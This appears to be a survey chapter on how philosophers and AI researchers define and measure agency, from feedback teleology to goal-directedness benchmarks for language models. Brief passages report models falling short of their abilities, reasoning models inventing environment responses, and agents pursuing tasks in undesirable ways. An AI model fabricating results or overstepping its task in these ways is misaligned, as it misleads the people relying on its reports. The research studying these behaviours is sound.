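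*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) combines reflective oracles with agents that predict their own actions, so an agent's choice can be evidence about what similar agents will do. In the *twin prisoner's dilemma*, an agent plays against an exact copy of itself. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. An agent gets more by defecting, whatever the copy does. But exact copies will make the same choice, so the only possible outcomes are 3 each or 1 each.

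The argument can also work for agents that are similar but not identical. If the other player makes the same choice with probability $p$, cooperating is worth $3p$ on average and defecting is worth $5(1-p) + p = 5 - 4p$. Cooperating is better when $p$ is above 5/7, or about 71%.

This reasoning follows *evidential* decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the world. Supporters of *causal* decision theory object that the agent's choice has no effect on its copy, so the agent gives up money for nothing. Meulemans and colleagues side with the evidential view for embedded agents, arguing that such an agent has good reason to expect other agents to be similar to it, because a world in which two agents run similar programs takes fewer bits to describe than one in which their programs are unrelated. They also prove that if the true world is among an agent's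 hypotheses, its predictions converge to the correct probabilities.

Meulemans and colleagues see a resemblance between their idealized agents, which no real computer could run, and current AI agents built on models that predict both observations and actions. But they point out that training by reward usually uses this predictive ability only as a starting point for the policy, not to anticipate how the world, and the agent in it, will change.

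## Which systems count as agents

Russell and Norvig's definition of an agent covers anything we can view as sensing and acting. Many people want a narrower definition and have proposed several tests, which we can try on a rock rolling down a hill, a thermostat, a chess program, a chatbot that answers a single message, and a coding agent. Hardly anyone calls the rock an agent, and most people would now call the coding agent one. The tests differ mainly on the other three.

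### Purpose as feedback

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) tried to make purpose a scientific concept again by identifying it from what a thing does, without examining how it works inside. They count any change in a thing relative to its surroundings as behavior, and then ask four questions about it.

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Does the thing supply the energy for the change? | Active, like a bird flapping its wings | Passive, like a thrown object |
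| Can we interpret the behavior as directed at some final condition? | Purposeful, like a target-seeking torpedo | Purposeless, like a roulette wheel |
| Do signals from the goal correct the behavior along the way? | Feedback, like the same torpedo | No feedback, like a snake's strike at a frog |
| Does the thing extrapolate the goal's path? | Predictive, like a cat running to where the mouse will be | Not predictive, like an amoeba following a source |

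A clock is built for a purpose, but it isn't purposeful by this standard because its movement doesn't lead to a final condition. A gun isn't purposeful either, because it can just as well be fired at random. The torpedo's purpose is intrinsic because its own mechanism steers it to the target.

Rosenblueth and colleagues' best evidence that one analysis fits both machines and animals came from medicine. A machine that corrects its course too strongly can overshoot by more each time. Patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain, look normal at rest, but when they lift a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it approaches the mouth. The researchers suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control feedback in movement.

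Rosenblueth and colleagues call a soaring bird passive because it only directs energy that remains outside it. A thermostat on the wall likewise only switches a furnace. Unless we count the furnace as part of the thermostat, the thermostat would also be passive and therefore not purposeful, even though it seems to be a clear case of purpose by feedback.

The philosopher Richard Taylor objected to the whole approach in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950). He noted that, by its definition of behavior, a motionless object "behaves" whenever the things around it move. He also raised the more serious problem of missing goals. Someone who gropes in the dark for matches that aren't there is acting with a purpose, but there are no matches to send back signals. And if any final state can count as a goal, then a rock rolling down a hill has the bottom as its goal. Taylor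 doubted that anyone could identify a machine's goal without tacitly bringing in human purposes.

Rosenblueth and Wiener replied that purpose has to be observable in the act itself, whatever the system is made of. If a car follows a man down a road to run him over, we analyze its behavior in the same way whether a person or a mechanism is steering. Taylor answered that purposeful behavior requires a desire for something and a belief, perhaps an unconscious one, that the behavior will bring it about.

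The car example is a good argument that materials don't matter, but it doesn't solve the problem of the missing matches. A better reply would put the goal inside the system, as a standard that the system compares with its observations. The person can then test for "matches in hand" and keep failing, just as a thermostat with a broken heater keeps testing for 20 degrees. But this requires looking inside the system, which Rosenblueth and colleagues had hoped to avoid.

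### When a goal is the better description

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed asking which description of a system is most useful. We can predict a system's behavior from its physical makeup (the *physical stance*), from what its designer built it to do (the *design stance*), or by treating it as a rational agent that acts on beliefs and desires (the *intentional stance*). For Dennett, a system has beliefs and desires if the intentional stance predicts its behavior reliably. For example, predicting a chess program's moves from its circuits is impractical, but we can easily predict that it will recapture a queen if we assume it wants to win.

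Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this idea into a calculation. They compare two kinds of explanation for a system's behavior. A *device* follows rules that map inputs directly to outputs, while an *agent* chooses outputs that serve some goal. If both kinds are equally likely at the start, then after someone observes a sequence of actions $y$, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent} \mid y) = \frac{M_g(y)}{M_g(y) + M_d(y)},$$

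where $M_g(y)$ is the average probability of those actions under all the goals considered, and $M_d(y)$ is the average under all the device rules.

Newton's laws predict that a falling stone follows a parabola, but "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't predict that path. A thermostat is a borderline case because "heat if it's too cold" and "keep the room near 20 degrees" are about equally simple. The network that proposed moves for the Go program AlphaGo is at the other extreme. It plays well even without search, simply by reacting to the board, but describing its mechanism means listing all its weights, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

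The method was tested on an object moving in a grid with walls and four balloons. Under the device rules, the object's next move depends on its last move and the kind of square in front of it. The agents head for one of the balloons by a shortest path, with occasional mistakes.

Suppose the object makes ten moves, each the only best move toward a certain balloon. Under the formulas, the agent explanation gives these moves a probability of at least 1/44, which is 1/4 for the choice of balloon times 1/11 for the unknown rate of mistakes. If all ten moves are the same response to the same situation, the device explanation gives them a probability of 1/286, so an agent is at least 6.5 times as likely as a device. If the route instead goes through five different situations, twice each, a device needs five separate rules, and the probability under the device explanation falls to 1/100,000. The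 odds in favor of an agent are then more than 2,000 to 1.

The table shows some of the paths they tried. The scores are negative natural logarithms of the probabilities, so lower is better, and a score one point lower means a probability about 2.7 times as high.

| Path | Device score | Agent score | More likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
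| Going straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent (99.9%) |
| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Random moves for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device (92%) |

These verdicts depend on which explanations are compared. The object that follows walls might have the goal of avoiding them, but that wasn't one of the four goals. In another run, the object headed for one balloon, then another. An agent that never changes its goal scored 92.1 on this path, worse than a device, which scored 64.5. When Orseau and colleagues allowed the agent to switch goals, its score improved to 30.3.

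Including every possible explanation doesn't remove the problem. A device's rules could then contain a small planning program and a goal, so the device explanation would never do much worse than the agent explanation. Penalizing devices for computing time avoids this, but if agents aren't also penalized for the time they spend planning, everything may start to look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by giving each goal a lower initial probability.

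### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) objects that this comparison considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water perfectly, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. The paper defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

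In their example, a mouse starts on the middle of three squares. Cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose only 75% of the time. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7$, and going left gets it with probability 0.3. If the ice became so slippery that the mouse ended up on its chosen side only 25% of the time, these probabilities would swap. A mouse that had learned this from repeated trials would start going left.

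Similar experiments can distinguish a goal from a means. The mouse responds to changes in the ice only because its position determines whether it gets the cheese. If the experimenters break that connection, the mouse stops responding to the ice, which shows that its position was only a means of getting the cheese.

A thermostat alone fails Kenton and colleagues' test for agency because it wouldn't change its behavior if its actions had different effects. Suppose someone rewires the heater so that "on" cools the room. When the room gets too cold, the thermostat sends "on" and keeps sending it as the room gets colder. But if the designers had known about the rewiring, they would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They treat trained networks the same way, because the training process adapts but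 the finished network usually doesn't. Orseau and colleagues consider AlphaGo's network a clear agent, while Kenton and colleagues would count it as one only if its training is included.

Kenton and colleagues regard this as an insight, since simple systems do get much of their apparent purpose from whoever or whatever made them. But including designers makes the test too easy to pass. If doors opened differently, people would make doorstops differently, so a doorstop considered together with its designers counts as an agent too. The same is true of the clock and the gun, which Rosenblueth and colleagues excluded for good reason. It seems more accurate to call the designers agents and the doorstop one of their tools.

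The coding agent raises a different difficulty. Suppose its editing tool starts saving changes to a copy of the file. The tests keep failing, so the agent looks in the folder and then edits the original with a shell command. It has adapted to a change in what its actions do, but it has followed the same policy throughout, because a policy in the strict sense gives an action for every possible history. The mouse, too, may have been following one fixed rule for learning from trials. The test for agency therefore works only after someone has distinguished learning a policy from carrying it out.

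Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, treat agency as a matter of degree. They rate systems on how they generate actions, represent the outcomes of those actions, and adapt. In their ratings, a thermostat only reacts, without modelling outcomes or adapting. A driverless car and a language model both adapt to their context, but the car models what its steering and braking will do, while the language model has only correlations between prompts and responses. People can also imagine what would have happened if they had acted differently, and can reconsider how they learn. The rating for language models seems too low for a coding agent, which can experiment to find out what a command does.

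### Goals of its own, and reasons

Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde (2009) proposed a much stricter definition, modeled on living things. In their view, an agent must distinguish itself from its surroundings, be the source of its own activity, and regulate that activity by its own norms. A bacterium that swims toward sugar uses the sugar to maintain its membrane and keep swimming. If it finds none, it dies, so things can go better or worse for the bacterium itself. A cold room is bad for the residents but makes no difference to the thermostat, and a failed test doesn't threaten the coding agent's existence. Sutton and Barto's can-collecting robot comes slightly closer, since it stops working if it doesn't recharge, but it doesn't build or repair itself.

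Whether an agent needs goals of its own is debatable. An employee working toward an employer's goals is still an agent. Miehling and colleagues deliberately require a system to choose its own means but not its own goals.

Philosophers usually define agency as the capacity for intentional action, a view that *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) calls the standard theory. An action is intentional if it can be explained by the agent's mental states, such as its goals. Donald Davidson argued that these states must also cause the action in the right way. He imagined a climber who wants to rid himself of the weight of another man on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do this. The thought so unnerves him that he lets go. His desire and belief caused the movement and would have justified it, yet he didn't let go intentionally.

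The philosopher Fred Dretske argued in 1999 that a thermostat is not an agent because the meaning of its internal state doesn't explain its behavior. The state of its sensor indicates the temperature, but that state controls the furnace because an engineer connected it that way. When a bird learns to avoid a bad-tasting butterfly, its internal state comes to control its behavior because of what the state indicates. Kenton and colleagues would disagree, but on Dretske's view a network that learned from the results of its own games might be closer to the bird than to the thermostat, even after its training has ended.

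The table applies these tests to the five systems.

| Test | Rock | Thermostat | Chess program | Chatbot, one reply | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does feedback guide it to a goal? | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Does a goal predict it better than a mechanism? | No | About equally well | Yes | Often | Yes |
| Would it adapt if its actions had different effects? | No | Only with its designers | A search program given new rules would; a fixed network wouldn't | If the prompt explains the change | If it is told or can observe the change |
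| Does it have norms of its own? | No | No | No | No | No |
| Does it act on beliefs and desires? | No | No | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |

### Does the answer depend on who is asking?

There may be no fact about which systems are agents until someone chooses a test. Abel and colleagues argue that agency is *frame-dependent*, meaning that any judgment about it is relative to a set of earlier choices. They start from four conditions, based mainly on those of Barandiaran and his coauthors, and argue that each depends on a choice.

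*Individuality* depends on where we draw the boundary, as with Bohr's stick.

Whether a system is *the source of its actions* depends on which variables we include in a causal model. When a wrecking ball hits a wall, the movement seems to start with the ball, and when a bird flaps its wings, the movement seems to start with the bird. But Kenton and colleagues admit that their method can give different answers depending on which variables the model includes. For example, some learning programs contain an "actor" that chooses actions and a "critic" that predicts the reward for each. A detailed model of such a program contains two agents with different goals, and a coarser model contains only one.

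Whether a system *has a goal* depends on what counts as a meaningful goal. We can describe a broken thermostat that always gives the same command as having the goal of giving that command, or a rock as having the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Behavior alone can't rule such goals out, because a reward that is always zero is consistent with anything a system does. We need some further principle, such as preferring goals that are simple or that help us predict what the system will do.

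*Adaptivity* depends on which changes in behavior count. A fixed policy is adaptive if it only has to give different actions for different inputs, but not if its action for the same input has to change over time.

Since a system must meet all four conditions to be an agent, Abel and colleagues conclude that agency depends on these choices too. They call the choices arbitrary, but their argument doesn't show this. Their claims about boundaries and causal models concern *plausible* boundaries and *plausible* variables, and if some choices are implausible, the choice isn't arbitrary. A car's speed is also relative to a frame of reference, but a police officer who measures it relative to the road isn't choosing arbitrarily, because that is the speed that matters for safety.

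The argument is also compatible with some verdicts being the same in every frame. The claim about the source of action, for instance, is only that different plausible models give different answers for some systems. The rock may fail under all of them. Experiments can also rule out many of the silly goals. A rock painted to look like a loaf of bread does nothing to restore its appearance, so the goal of convincing people that it's a rock doesn't predict what it does. Abel and colleagues leave open which principles for choosing a frame are defensible, and mention predictive power as a candidate.

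### Agents "as if"

Simon McGregor, Martin Biehl, Nathaniel Virgo and others ask when we can consistently treat a system *as if* it were an agent, and leave aside whether it really is one. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, define an agent as a system together with an interpretation that assigns a belief to each internal state. These beliefs must change by Bayes' rule as inputs arrive, and the system's actions must be the best ones given its beliefs and some goal.

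The counter that solved the tiger problem is an example. We can interpret each lead as a probability that the tiger is on the side with more reports, because each new report changes the counter exactly as Bayes' rule would change that probability. The beliefs have to be consistent but don't have to be correct, so the counter would still qualify if there were no tiger.

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, consider only a system's outward behavior. They prove that every deterministic behavior is the only optimal one for some goal and environment, because we can always imagine an environment in which any departure from that behavior makes success impossible. Finding that a system acts optimally for some goal therefore can't distinguish agents from everything else. In the more technical companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor,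 timorl and Virgo (2025) doubt that anyone can draw the distinction in the way Orseau and colleagues propose.

They also find that the beliefs we attribute to a system can depend on its goal. Suppose an agent only needs to succeed once. On its first step, it succeeds with 90% probability and enters room X, where action A would bring a second success. Otherwise it enters room Y, where it needs action B to succeed. The agent can't tell the rooms apart. It should always choose B, because in room X it has already succeeded. An observer could therefore interpret it as certain that it is in room Y, although there is a 90% chance that it is in room X.

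McGregor and colleagues consider it a strength that their framework allows many interpretations, but they concede that it doesn't show which ones are better. For that we need a method like Orseau and colleagues', which ranks explanations once someone has listed them. We can test how much the choice of list matters by trying other reasonable lists. The path straight to a balloon would probably look like an agent's on most of them, but the verdict on the path between two balloons reversed when the agent could switch goals.

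### Measuring goal-directedness

Researchers have also tried to measure how strongly a system pursues a goal. MacDermott and colleagues ask how much better than chance we can predict its decisions by assuming that it has a certain goal. For a single decision with $n$ options, their score is

$$\max_\beta\, \mathbb{E}\big[\ln \pi_\beta(a)\big] - \ln \tfrac{1}{n}.$$

The policy $\pi_\beta$ favors actions that serve the goal, more strongly when $\beta$ is larger, so the measure doesn't assume the system is perfect. Suppose a mouse can see whether cheese is on its left or its right. If it goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, the average logarithm is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69. One that always goes away from it also scores 0.69, because its behavior is just as unlikely to happen by chance.

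MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on policies in a small grid with a cliff and a goal square, not on language models. Scores fell as the policies became more random and as more squares counted as the goal, because reaching the goal was then weaker evidence that a policy was trying to reach it. They warn that applying the measure to the text a language model writes would reveal little about the model, since every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score for the goal of producing its own outputs. McGregor and colleagues' theorem is another form of the same problem.

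Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure something else, which is whether a model makes full use of its abilities. Their score is

$$\frac{\text{actual result} - \text{random result}}{\text{result with full use of its abilities} - \text{random result}}.$$

In one task, a model is given up to five simulated blocks and has to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, and each measurement has a typical error of 10%, so the model should measure each block several times. With five blocks, two random ones make a tower of 15.0 cm on average, and the two tallest make 17.5 cm. If a model can measure well enough to reach 17.3 cm but builds towers of 16.7 cm, it scores $1.7/2.3 \approx 0.74$, which is its gain over random choice divided by the gain it could have made.

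The researchers estimated each model's abilities by testing it on each part of the task separately. They tested eight models in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each combination of task and number of blocks. In other tasks, the models had to divide the blocks into two towers of similar height, sometimes with a 20% chance that the environment would replace an action with a random one.

Most models did not use their abilities fully. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and continued without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building a requested tower, but did no better than other models when it also had to plan the tower. Telling a model to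 "really go for it" helped somewhat, but the model still fell short of its abilities.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all the tasks, which suggests that the score measures something stable about them. But all eight models are now old, and the researchers left out models with extended reasoning because these often made up the environment's responses. A low score may not mean that a model pursues goals weakly. Training may have taught the models to keep their answers short, and stopping early can be right if every measurement uses resources. A high score doesn't make something an agent either, since a thermostat would presumably score 1 because it can't perform below its ability.

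Later work looks at too much effort as well as too little. *Just Do It!?* (2025) examines "blind goal-directedness" in agents that operate computers, which is the tendency to pursue a task in ways they shouldn't. A language model reads the agent's reasoning and actions, along with a description of the screen at each step, and judges separately whether the agent intended something undesirable and whether it carried this out. The separate judgments distinguish an agent that avoided harm through good judgment from one that lacked the skill to do it.

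In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared a language model agent's moves through a grid with the best possible moves, and also examined the model's internal activity. The model encoded a rough map with its own position and the goal's, and its moves were broadly consistent with this map. As it reasoned, its internal activity shifted from encoding the map toward encoding the next move. This is more direct evidence of a goal than behavior alone, because an observer can attribute a goal to a system when nothing inside the system corresponds to it. The evidence would be stronger if altering the map changed the moves, as with the Othello network.

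### Executing a policy and generating one

Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, proposes a distinction for engineers: "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal." A Kubernetes operator, for example, is a program that compares the actual configuration of a cluster of computers with the one its owner specified and applies known corrections. It runs unattended for months, but a developer decided in advance what it would do in each situation. Foster says it *executes* a policy, whereas a coding agent *generates* one after receiving its goal.

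Foster places systems on a scale from fixed procedures, through adjustable policies and planners, to open-ended generators. The thermostat is a fixed procedure. A chess program that searches is a planner, since it works out a line of play during the game.

One objection is that planners have generated courses of action for decades, including Shakey's planner and one that NASA used on a spacecraft about 25 years ago. Foster replies that engineers had to give those planners a model of every action. A coding agent, by contrast, often has to learn as it works what a tool does, which observations matter and whether it can undo an action.

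Foster requires an agent to have a goal, a policy generator, memory, and a way to observe and act on an environment. A language model that retains nothing between calls is therefore not an agent, and neither is a robot that follows a set path.

The distinction depends on what we mean by a policy. In the strict sense, a coding agent executes one too, because its model's weights stay the same while it works, and Foster acknowledges that the model is a fixed function. It would be clearer to say that the coding agent generates *plans*. There is still a practical difference, because an engineer can read a Kubernetes operator's rules before running it, but nobody can read a coding agent's plan for a task it hasn't received yet. The engineer has to test whatever produces the plans instead.

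Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, argues that the word now covers too much. Two papers at the same conference had "agents" in their titles, but one was about groups of language models that make medical decisions and the other was about programs that learn games such as hide and seek. Researchers who build tests for agents also make different assumptions about what an agent is, so their results are hard to compare. Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings had warned in 1995 that "agent" might become a "noise term". Willison (2025) was more optimistic, but only about agents built on language models.

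Bent proposes three minimum requirements. An agent must change its environment in a lasting and measurable way, pursue goals through several planned steps, and keep track of the environment's state between interactions. These requirements exclude basic chatbots and thermostats. Bent would then rate systems that qualify separately on interaction with their environment, learning, autonomy, goal complexity, and consistency over time.

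The ratings would give readers more information than the word "agent" does, but the minimum requirements are too strict. Bent also says that an agent's goals should adapt to the environment instead of staying fixed. A chess program always has the same goal, and so does any system that learns to maximize a fixed reward. Taken literally, the new definition would exclude most of what reinforcement learning researchers have called agents for decades.
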